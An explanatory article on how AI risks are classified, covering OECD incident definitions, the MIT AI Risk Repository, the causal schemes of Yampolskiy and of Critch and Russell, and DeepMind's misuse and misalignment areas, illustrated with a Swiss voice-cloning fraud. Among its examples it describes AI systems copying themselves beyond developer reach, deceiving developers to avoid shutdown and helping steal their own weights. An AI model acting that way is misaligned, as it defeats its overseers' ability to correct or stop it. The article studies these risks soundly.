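# How AI Risks Are Sorted into Categories

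## What is being sorted and the words for it

AI risk classification means sorting the dangers of artificial intelligence into categories, such as misuse by criminals, loss of human control or harm to society at large. Governments, AI companies, academic researchers and the maintainers of incident databases all do this differently. A set of categories with rules for placing items in them is called a taxonomy or, more simply, a scheme. Much recent work covers general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

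### One fraud, described four ways

In January 2026, news broke that a company in the Swiss canton of Schwyz had lost several million francs to a scammer using a voice faked with AI. *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*, a Biometric Update article citing the Swiss broadcaster SRF, reports that an entrepreneur received phone calls over two weeks from someone who sounded like a trusted business partner. He made several transfers to a bank account in Asia before the fraud was discovered.

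This was plainly a crime. In *Week 4* (2026), Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) discussed the case under "CEO fraud", a scam in which someone poses as a manager or other authority figure to get a payment.

It is just as accurate to call it a failed safeguard. The NCSC advises firms to have a second person approve every payment, and to check an urgent request by calling the sender on a number they already know. Either step, properly followed, might have stopped the transfers. On this description, the weak point is the payment procedure, and the voice-cloning software worked as its users intended.

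A psychologist might describe a voice-cloning scam as a case of misplaced trust. The NCSC points out that employees usually carry out instructions from senior management quickly and without question. Fraudsters exploit this. Misplaced trust need not be careless, because most people can no longer reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one, according to the experts in CNN's *AI 'voice cloning' scams are on the rise*.

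The case is also part of a trend. *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams*, from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, dates what is considered the first fraud of this kind to 2019, when the head of a British subsidiary sent €220,000 to criminals who had cloned the voice of his German superior. Reports of CEO fraud to the NCSC, including cases that did not involve AI, rose from 719 in 2024 to 971 in 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Now Fakes the Whole Meeting* cites an FBI count of more than 22,000 complaints of AI-related fraud in the United States in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. Those figures include phishing emails and romance scams as well as cloned voices, so they are a poor measure of voice cloning alone. They are probably also too low, since congressional researchers estimate that fewer than 5% of voice-clone victims report their losses.

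These descriptions are all true, but they point to different people: the police, the finance department, whoever trains the staff, and the legislators or banks who could change conditions for everyone. A scheme that allows only one label per event forces its users to choose one description.

### Hazard, risk, incident and harm

Sorting also goes wrong when people have not first decided what kind of thing they are sorting. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words mean different things in the fields they come from.

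Safety engineers have the clearest definitions of hazard and risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering to advanced AI, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and its severity. A language model that produces text biased against some group is a hazard. The risk depends on how often this is likely to happen in a given use and how badly it would hurt the people affected. The risk is therefore small in a tool for writing party invitations and much larger in a tool for screening job applicants.

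Harm is the damage itself, and an incident is an event that causes it. The standard reference for these terms is *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It first separates actual from potential harm, then grades cases of actual harm as incidents, serious incidents or disasters, and cases of potential harm as hazards or serious hazards. Experts and government officials deliberated over the definitions for more than 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, a post on the OECD's AI website.

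The law and technology blog beSpacific reproduces the central definition. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
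- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The Schwyz fraud meets the definition because the use of an AI system led to a loss of property. The definition does not require a malfunction.

Near misses are harder to classify. Suppose the entrepreneur had grown suspicious and hung up. Nobody would have lost money, so the call would not be an incident under the OECD's wording. It looks more like a hazard, the OECD's term for potential danger. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes incident reporting as documenting cases in which AI failed or people misused it "in a potentially harmful way". That description includes near misses. A company can learn as much from a fraud that almost worked as from one that did, so "incident" has the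 wider sense from here on.

Some schemes sort possible risks, including ones that nobody has yet suffered, while others start from actual incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of other people's classifications, lists both kinds in its *Repository Update* (2025). A framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI divides possible risks into misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. Li and colleagues built their scheme from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and Stanley and Lettie built theirs from 135 incidents with chatbots.

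People who sort past events can ask what happened, who did it and who suffered, but categories based only on those events will have no place for harms that have not occurred yet. Sorting possible risks makes room for any imaginable harm, but the sorter has only a description of each risk, often a single line, and no facts to settle doubtful cases.

### Six categories

Six categories recur in the literature, under varying names and in various groupings.

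| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An AI system acts outside human control, and people find control hard or impossible to regain. | A system copies itself to servers that its developer cannot reach and goes on running after an attempt to shut it down. |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause harm or commit a crime, fraud included. | Fraudsters clone a business partner's voice and ask for a transfer. |
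| Technical failure | A system does its task badly or unreliably, and nobody intends the harm. | A coding assistant writes a faulty program that takes a clinic's booking system offline. |
| Overreliance | Someone trusts or depends on an AI system more than its reliability, or that person's own interest, warrants. | A man with chest pains follows a chatbot's advice and does not call a doctor. |
| Privacy loss | People lose control over who obtains or uses information about them. | A chatbot gives a stranger's home address, which it picked up from its training data. |
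| Society-wide harm | The widespread use of AI damages jobs, institutions or public life. | Publishers stop hiring junior writers because AI produces the first drafts. |

The categories overlap. If the chatbot told the man with chest pains that he had indigestion, his case is a technical failure as well as overreliance. The table describes the main idea of each category but doesn't set exact boundaries between them.

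### Who sorts, and what for

Researchers sort AI risks to see which ones their colleagues have studied and which they have neglected, so they tend to favour broad schemes with many categories.

The categories a regulator uses can determine a company's legal duties. If a law obliges companies to report "serious incidents", a company needs to know whether a given event is one. techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* argues that British firms need clear terms to understand their duties as rules such as the European Union's AI Act take shape. techUK is the industry's trade association, so it represents companies that have to comply with such rules. Governments also have an interest in common terms if they want their rules to work alongside those of other countries, but the OECD leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards its own rules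 will cover.

AI companies use categories to set limits on themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. These frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, in which a company promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated threshold, such as a certain ability to help with biological weapons. A category works here only if the company can test for it, so vague or slow-moving harms are hard to cover this way.

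Incident databases count incidents, and the totals are meaningless unless two people would apply the categories in the same way to the same news story. Some of the experience of running these databases went into the OECD's definitions. UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology* names two of the organization's researchers, Kevin Paeth and Sean McGregor, who had worked on the AI Incident Database and then served as experts in the drafting.

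### How far the schemes disagree

The best measure of the disagreement comes from MIT's *The AI Risk Repository*, for which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents that each propose a classification of AI risks. The reliability of these figures depends on how the team collected them.

On 4 April 2024, the team searched one large index of academic literature and seven preprint servers for texts that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". Together with references, citing works and experts' suggestions, the search yielded 17,288 different records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from each decision and shows the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped once they had met a set of conditions, one of which was finding 50 irrelevant records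 in a row. By then they had screened 7,945 records, and they excluded the other 9,343 unread.

Stopping early saves months of work but can miss relevant papers, as it did at first. A bug had put one of four key papers that the team already knew to be relevant several thousand places down the queue. The reviewers switched to a different model, which ranked that paper among the first two records.

To be included, a document had to propose its own structured classification of risks across several sectors and places. The team excluded works on a single type of risk or a single industry, and anything not in English. Of 91 documents read in full, 43 qualified. Between May 2024 and December 2025 people recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74. Only 21 of the 74 came from the original search, while 40 came from recommendations at various stages, so the collection partly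 reflects who knew about the project. Most of the documents are recent, with 93% appearing after 2020.

Five of the researchers then copied every risk category and subcategory into a database and kept the original authors' wording. So 1,725 is not a count of separate dangers. Two documents that both warn of biased decisions contribute two entries, and a category can stand in the list beside its own subcategories. The number shows how much classifying has gone on. (Smaller totals in circulation, such as 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, describe earlier versions.)

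Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries by cause and into 24 subdomains, or kinds of harm. The average framework covered 8 of the 24, the narrowest covered one, and the broadest covered 20. More than three quarters of the documents dealt with the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Only 7% mentioned risks from interactions between AI systems, and only 3% mentioned the welfare of AI systems.

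The figure of 8 probably understates the frameworks' breadth somewhat. A single researcher assigned each entry to the one subdomain that fitted best, even when it touched several. An entry on AI-generated disinformation, for instance, bears on both misinformation and misuse but counts only once. About 13% of the entries were too vague to place or did not fit the team's definition of risk. Some frameworks were not meant to cover everything; 13 of the documents dealt specifically with large language models. Nobody outside the team has yet tested whether other people would code the entries the same way. Even so, a gap of 16 subdomains out of 24 is too large for coding alone to explain. A reader who relies on one typical framework will miss many risks that others include.

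The repository also uses the word "risk" loosely. Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI, and they record neither likelihood nor severity. Engineers would call most of the 1,725 entries hazards. If a kind of harm has many entries in the database, many authors have written about it, but it is not necessarily likely or severe.

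Frameworks can also use the same word for different risks. Slattery and colleagues borrow the term "jingle-jangle fallacies" from psychology for the mistakes of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, or that one thing is two because it has two names. Their example of the first is "privacy", which in one framework refers to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data and in another to freedom from government surveillance. A developer could remove every personal detail from its training data and still sell the model to a police force that uses it to track protesters. The repository lists such leaks under privacy and security, and malicious surveillance under misuse.

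"Systemic risk" is more confusing, because both of its meanings have official backing. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean risk that results from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, such as the loss of jobs. In the EU's AI Act, it means risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models. A single very capable model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen would be a systemic risk under the EU's definition, but Bengio and colleagues would classify this as malicious use. The Shanghai framework uses "misuse" to mean much the same thing as "malicious use".

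## Sorting by cause: who acted, whether they meant it, and when

Many schemes sort AI risks by cause: who acted, whether they meant to do harm, and when things went wrong. Sorting this way can show where somebody could have stepped in. But most harms have more than one cause, so a scheme needs a rule for deciding which of them counts.

### From eight pathways to three questions

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) offered what he believed was the first systematic account of how an AI system becomes dangerous. He classified each pathway by both timing and cause. The timing is either before or after deployment, when the system goes into use. There are four possible causes: someone makes the system dangerous on purpose, someone does so by mistake, its environment makes it dangerous, or it becomes dangerous independently by modifying itself.

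A programmer who sabotages a system during development makes it dangerous on purpose, before deployment. The category is on purpose, after deployment if a hacker later changes the objective of a system built to cure cancer so that it tries to cause as many cases as possible. The Schwyz voice-cloning fraud would go in the same cell, because Yampolskiy includes people who order a working system to do something illegal. Bugs and badly chosen goals count as mistakes. The environment column covers more unusual causes, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware, or an AI that somebody extracts from an alien radio signal. A system that rewrites itself until it pursues its own goals has become dangerous independently.

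Yampolskiy worried most about AI made dangerous on purpose, because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault. That also makes his cells hard to separate. He concedes that most of the problems he lists would fit several cells, and that he put each one where he thought it most likely to occur. He also found the line between before and after deployment very blurry for systems that improve themselves. The grid helps people think of ways things could go wrong, but two people using it to count incidents would probably get different totals.

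Slattery and colleagues adapted the grid for the MIT AI Risk Repository. Their version, the causal taxonomy, records three separate answers for each risk:

- Entity: whether a human or an AI system makes the decision or takes the action that causes the risk.
- Intent: whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

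Each question also has an "other" option for risks that fit both answers or are unclearly described. The Schwyz fraud counts as human, intentional and post-deployment.

The MIT version classifies entity and intent separately, so it distinguishes cases that Yampolskiy's grid groups together. The grid separates deliberate acts from mistakes only for people, and puts everything an AI system does of its own accord in one column. In the MIT version, an AI system can cause harm intentionally, for instance by deceiving its developers so that they don't shut it down, or unintentionally, for instance by misreading an X-ray.

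The definition of "intentional" is wider than the everyday one. Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot that it expects will leave some users more isolated. On a literal reading, the isolation is intentional because it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even though the company would have preferred to avoid it.

Slattery and colleagues were able to code 1,480 of their 1,725 entries by cause. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans, and placed 21% under "other" (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. Of the risks coded, 62% arose after deployment and 13% before it, while the remaining 25% spanned both periods or had no clear time.

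The percentages count entries in other people's frameworks, so the slightly higher figure for AI is not evidence that AI systems cause more harm than people do. An entry's wording can also decide its code. "Chatbots give false medical advice" sounds like a risk from AI, while "Companies release chatbots without checking their medical advice" sounds like a risk from humans, though the patient suffers the same harm either way. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human-caused risks with training requirements and the AI-caused ones with technical standards, but a regulator might well want both for the chatbot.

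The timing figures have a similar weakness. Developers now deploy a model, watch how it behaves, retrain it and release it again, so the same week can fall both before and after deployment. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this but still think the low share of pre-deployment risks deserves attention, because researchers who look mainly at products in use could overlook dangers that arise during development.

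### Accidents, misuse and structure

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), writers on AI policy in the late 2010s usually sorted risks into two categories, accidents and misuse. Misuse meant using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes.

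Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both categories drew attention to the last step before the harm. If that step is a criminal's decision, the obvious remedy is to deter the criminal or take away the tool. If it is a technical fault, the remedy is for the engineer to be more careful. Both remedies depend on changing one agent, and they argue that in many situations this would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

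Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables made war more likely by forcing governments to choose quickly between mobilising their whole armies and not mobilising at all. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them.

AI could have a comparable effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a government that feared losing this ability might escalate first in a crisis, and war could follow even if no AI weapons were involved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress that nobody knows how plausible this is. They see similar mechanisms when AI makes it cheaper to replace workers, or gives large companies an advantage that small ones cannot match.

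Conversely, incentives can contribute to accidents. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

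The engineers could have left the brake on, so the structural argument has to be that another team under the same pressure might well have made the same choice. That is plausible but hard to prove from one crash. Where it is true, the remedy is to change the conditions for everyone at once, through regulation and legal liability. This is much harder between countries, since no authority stands above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. He still thought the United States might have to adopt them if its adversaries gained an advantage from operating at machine speed.

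Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside accidents and misuse, but many later schemes made it a separate category.

### When the danger was known

The AI researcher Krueger (2023) objects to the pair for a different reason in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) He expects such a catastrophe to come from developers who negligently release systems without properly weighing the possible harm to everyone else. He writes that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit.

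Krueger thinks neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits this case. Calling it an accident suggests that it was unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended the harm and the technology did exactly what they wanted, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He later added that he objected less to the words than to treating them as the only two possibilities.

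Many of the replies to Krueger's post were about what "accident" means. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the term that excused people, since it implies that no particular person or company was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes cited President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island, which had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu noted, however, that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Krueger granted that Shah had a point, but still feared that talk of accidents would make people think developers only need to take more care, when their incentives push them to take less.

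Other commenters wanted to keep the distinction, whatever it was called. Byrnes finds that newcomers who hear "AI could kill everyone" assume that someone would have to want it, so he needs a term for a disaster that the people who switched the system on did not want. Rob Bensinger bases the distinction on whether the developers intended the bad outcome. He counts it as an accident when a would-be dictator loses control of his own AI, because what that person wanted no longer matters. He also advised against renaming the category "recklessness", because a researcher who doesn't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for somebody else.

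The replies seem right that people use the word "accident" even when someone is to blame. But the two-way split is still a poor one for existential risk, as Byrnes himself agreed by the end. He imagined two countries that each order an AI to win a war, and everyone dies in the crossfire. Both systems pursued the goals their designers gave them, and he wouldn't necessarily call either country a bad actor.

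Having only two categories also creates a practical problem, because a fault that nobody foresaw goes in the same place as one that managers had known about for a year. Better testing might catch the first fault, but the managers already have their test results and must be made to act on them. The MIT definition of intent has the opposite drawback, since read literally it groups those managers with fraudsters. Separating all three cases requires asking what people expected and, as a separate question, what they wanted.

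### A decision tree for accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms by three separate questions: whose actions led to them, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

Their method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have thought of every way a system can fail. The engineer starts with the condition to avoid and divides it with a series of questions. If the answers to each question cover every possibility, the branches together cover every case. Critch and Russell think Yampolskiy's grid fails this test because it depends on a system's creators sharing one intention. When several systems built for different purposes interact, there may be no shared intention to classify. They also admit that a scheme can cover every harm without being useful, such as one that sorts harms by whether they happened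 on a prime-numbered day of the month.

The tree applies once AI technology has led to harm on the scale of a whole society. The sorting goes through five yes-or-no questions in order and stops at the first "no."

| Question | Result if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and briefly wiped over $1 trillion off US shares. |
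| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | A free advice chatbot becomes hugely popular, and whole groups of friends follow its suggestions and leave their jobs. |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | An email assistant gets more approval when it makes users anxious, and gradually teaches them to distrust one another. |
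| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system running although its own staff warn that it may be harming users. |
| Were they primarily state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Someone alters a therapy program so that it inflicts psychological trauma. |

If the answer to the last question is yes, the risk is Type 6, state weaponization, which includes the use of AI in war. All the examples except the flash crash are hypothetical.

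Type 4 now separates Krueger's negligent developer from both criminals and people who make honest mistakes. Much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural falls under Type 1. But the tree has no question about the AI system itself. If a model escaped the control of a single developer who meant no harm, the result would be Type 2, Type 3 or Type 4, depending on what the developer had expected. A faulty email assistant could get any of the same labels. Critch and Russell do take loss of control seriously, and one of their longest stories is about automated companies that trade more and more with one another until people can no longer stop them. They label it Type 1 because no single institution built the system as a whole.

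### A fraud, a fatal error and a race

The tree looks mechanical, but the answers depend a good deal on how the sorter describes the case.

A single loss in Schwyz does not meet the opening condition, because Critch and Russell count harm to individuals as societal only once it is sufficiently widespread. Suppose instead that voice-cloning fraud became so common that people stopped trusting the telephone. If dozens of companies and hobbyists had released similar cloning tools, nobody would be primarily accountable and the harm would be Type 1. If one company's tool lay behind the frauds, the type would depend on what the company expected. A small team that released a research prototype and thought few people would notice would fall under Type 2. A company that planned for millions of customers would fall under Type 3 if it did not foresee a substantial risk, and under Type 4 if it foresaw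 the risk and went ahead. Type 5, the criminal category, would apply only if the criminals themselves counted as the creators.

This is an odd result for an obvious crime. It arises because the questions are about the people who made the technology, and fraudsters are usually customers. Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 5 is broader than their diagram and includes people who repurpose delivery drones to carry explosives. A sorter could follow the broader version and treat anyone who adapts a system as one of its creators, but a fraudster who uploads a recording to a cloning website has adapted very little. It would help to write down how to treat users before using the tree to classify misuse.

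For the fatal error, one death is again too few. A large enough case would be a fleet of self-driving cars that fails to brake across a whole country, killing hundreds of people. A single company built the cars and surely expected them to have a major impact. If nobody there expected a substantial risk, this is Type 3. If the engineers had disabled the emergency brake and understood the danger, as in the Uber case, it is Type 4. The crashes would look the same either way, so an investigator would need the company's emails and test records to choose between the two types. Even these might not be enough, because the engineers may have known something the directors did not, and the tree has no rule for whose knowledge counts.

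Laboratories in a race might each shorten their safety tests because the others have done so, until one laboratory's model causes a disaster. Someone who blames the race will find no unified group behind it and classify the disaster as Type 1. If they start from the model instead, they will find a single laboratory that expected a major impact. That laboratory would struggle to deny that it also expected a substantial risk if its executives signed the 2023 statement, cited by Critch and Russell, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Since the laboratory did not intend the harm, the disaster would then be Type 4.

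Both sorters have followed the rules, but the tree gives a single answer only after someone has decided which part of the story to classify. Type 1 suggests limits for the whole industry and Type 4 suggests penalties for the laboratory, and a government could want both.

### Schemes built around remedies

Some authors care less about covering every case than about grouping risks that call for similar action. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name four sources of catastrophe, each with its own kind of cause:

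- malicious use, where the cause is intentional;
- an AI race, where the cause is environmental or structural;
- organizational risks, where the cause is accidental;
- rogue AIs, where the cause is internal to the technology.

These causes closely match Yampolskiy's four columns, although "environmental" now refers to competition between companies and between armies rather than to cosmic rays. "Accidental" also now refers less to the bug itself and more to the organization that failed to catch it. Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, and they recommend audits, better information security and a stronger safety culture. For rogue AIs, they put more weight on technical research because they regard control as a problem inherent in the technology.

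The boundaries between these categories are loose. Under malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss people who deliberately release uncontrolled AI agents. Under rogue AIs, they describe a bad actor who gives agents ambitious goals and too little supervision, until the agents begin to seek power. These could easily be the same person, in which case the cause is intentional at first and becomes internal once the agents seek power.

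Google DeepMind has a related scheme, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that at least matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental work.) The lead author is the same Rohin Shah who had defended the word "accident" against Krueger. His team's four areas do without it:

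- Misuse: a user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", against the developer's intent. A hacker might use a model to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give confident answers that satisfy human checkers, although it knows that they are wrong.
- Mistakes: the AI system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would lead to harmful consequences the developer did not intend. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
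- Structural risks: the harm arises from dynamics among several people, organizations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, how well its aims match what its developers want) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues count a system as causing harm "knowingly" if the reason for the harmful output lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict the harm. The system doesn't need to have anything like a conscious plan or be able to explain itself. A learned prejudice against some loan applicants therefore counts as misalignment. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral it hasn't been told about, that counts as a mistake. This distinction is hard to apply to real incidents because the evidence may be inside the model.

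The definition of structural risk in the paper, which Dafoe co-wrote, turns his and Zwetsloot's argument into a demanding test. The Uber crash would not count as structural, because leaving the emergency brake on would have prevented the death. A disaster caused by a laboratory race would count only if it would have happened even with one of the laboratories behaving better.

Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and leave gaps. One gap arises because the first three definitions include the phrase "against the developer's intent", or something close to it. If a criminal group built its own model for running scams, the model would be doing what its developer wanted, so the harm would not be misuse, misalignment or a mistake. It need not be structural either. In the Critch and Russell tree, the harm would be a clear Type 5 if it were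 widespread enough.

This matters less for the paper's purpose than it would for the police, who would need a category for the scammers' model. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, where a developer can help by blocking dangerous requests, restricting access to a model and monitoring how it behaves. They leave mistakes aside because they expect ordinary testing to prevent severe harm, and structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions.

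Two schemes with government backing are coarser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, meaning society-wide effects. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control, which Shah and colleagues would usually divide between mistakes and misalignment. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) also has three categories: risks inherent in the technology, such as flaws in models and data; risks in its application; and "derivative" risks, meaning the wider consequences of its use for society.

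The two sets of three categories are similar but not identical. Malicious use requires bad intent. The Chinese application category is defined by the risk arising when the technology is used, so it can include risks from careless users as well as criminals.

### When people and AI systems share the cause

Each of these schemes has trouble classifying harm that needs both a person and an AI system. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither "misuse" nor "misalignment" covers the roles of both the criminal and the model. Shah and colleagues recommend combining the safeguards for both areas. Overreliance is a more everyday case, since a chatbot's bad advice does harm only when somebody believes it.

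The MIT team's "other" option for entity is meant for such cases. It holds 21% of the coded risks, or roughly 310 entries, but some of these are there because their authors never made clear who or what was responsible. Slattery and colleagues do not report how many there are of each kind, so the 21% can't be used to estimate how often people and AI systems cause harm together.

The true share may well be higher, because the coders worked from short descriptions, which tend to mention only one cause. An entry about an AI system that rejects loan applicants from a minority group would probably go under AI, although people chose the training data and decided to use the system. Slattery and colleagues say that many risks emerge from interaction between humans and AI, and that the frameworks they collected rarely discuss how.

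Chains of events also complicate sorting, because their causes can act at different times. In one scenario from Hendrycks and colleagues, competition leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. The entity is easy to code because all the causes are human, but intent is harder because the company was careless and the final user was malicious.

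When an incident is well documented, a sorter can code each contribution separately instead of forcing a single choice. In the Uber case, the engineers' decision to disable the brake would be one entry and the pressure from management another, both coded as human. Whether the engineers' decision was intentional in the MIT sense depends on how likely they thought a crash was. The timing is also arguable, because the car was still under development but already driving on public roads.

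## Sorting by the kind of harm

Schemes based on harm sort AI risks by what AI damages, such as people's health, money, privacy or jobs. A sorter can classify the Uber crash by harm knowing only that somebody died, whereas classifying it by cause requires finding out what the engineers knew. Much of the later work on harm-based schemes builds on a list that researchers at the AI company DeepMind drew up in 2021.

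### From 21 risks to 24 subdomains

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, as when a model repeats stereotypes or works less well in some languages;
- information hazards, meaning leaks of private data and correct guesses about private matters;
- misinformation harms, such as bad legal or medical advice;
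- malicious uses, such as personalised scams or code for viruses;
- human-computer interaction harms, as when users overestimate a chatbot because it seems human;
- automation, access and environmental harms, such as worse jobs and the environmental cost of running the models.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" to show which had already happened. It left out risks that depended on abilities several years away, anything that required superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and harms from training, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. A conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, followed in 2022.

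Slattery and colleagues adapted this list for the MIT AI Risk Repository. They tried sorting the risks they had collected into the existing categories, and changed the categories until the relevant risks fit. The resulting domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; 1.2 exposure to toxic content; 1.3 unequal performance across groups |
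| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 compromise of privacy; 2.2 security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 false or misleading information; 3.2 pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 overreliance and unsafe use; 5.2 loss of human agency and autonomy |
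| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 power centralization; 6.2 inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 devaluation of human effort; 6.4 competitive dynamics; 6.5 governance failure; 6.6 environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 multi-agent risks |

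The first six domains still resemble the DeepMind areas. The seventh has no counterpart among them and includes the long-term dangers that Weidinger and colleagues had set aside.

Seven of the subdomains are worth knowing in more detail, because many doubtful cases fall in or between them:

- **2.1** covers AI systems that memorise and leak personal data, or infer private facts about people who have not agreed to it. It also includes the loss of confidential intellectual property.
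- **4.3** covers the use of AI "to gain a personal advantage over others" through cheating, fraud, blackmail or manipulation.
- **5.1** covers users who trust AI, rely on it or treat it as human, and so become dependent on it or use it where they shouldn't, for instance in a medical emergency.
- **5.2** covers people who hand key decisions to AI, and AI decisions that reduce people's control over their own lives.
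- **7.1** covers systems that act against ethical standards or human goals, "especially the goals of designers or users". Such a system might deceive people, seek power or spread copies of itself.
- **7.2** covers systems with abilities that make mass harm more likely, such as developing weapons, manipulating people or attacking computer networks.
- **7.3** covers systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions".

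The Schwyz fraud fits 4.3 well, since the full description includes impersonating a trusted person for money. The description also includes plagiarism, so 4.3 also covers a student who hands in a chatbot's essay. An AI system that escapes its developer belongs in 7.1, although the name of 5.2 is easy to misread as loss of control.

Not all the domains describe kinds of harm. Domain 4 is defined by what the user intended, and most of domain 7 by what is wrong with the system. The same financial loss goes under 4.3 if a scammer used AI to cause it, but under 3.1 if the victim lost the money because a chatbot misinformed him about tax. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that some risks span several domains, and that the taxonomy contains hazards as well as harms. Subdomain 7.2, for example, is clearly a hazard.

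### NIST's twelve risks

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a shorter list for generative AI. Its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) defines twelve risks for organizations to manage. The last column shows one way to regroup the twelve, suggested in a footnote to the profile.

| Risk | What it covers | Suggested group |
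|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | Confident but false output, often called hallucination | Technical |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice to harm oneself or break the law | Technical |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | All three |
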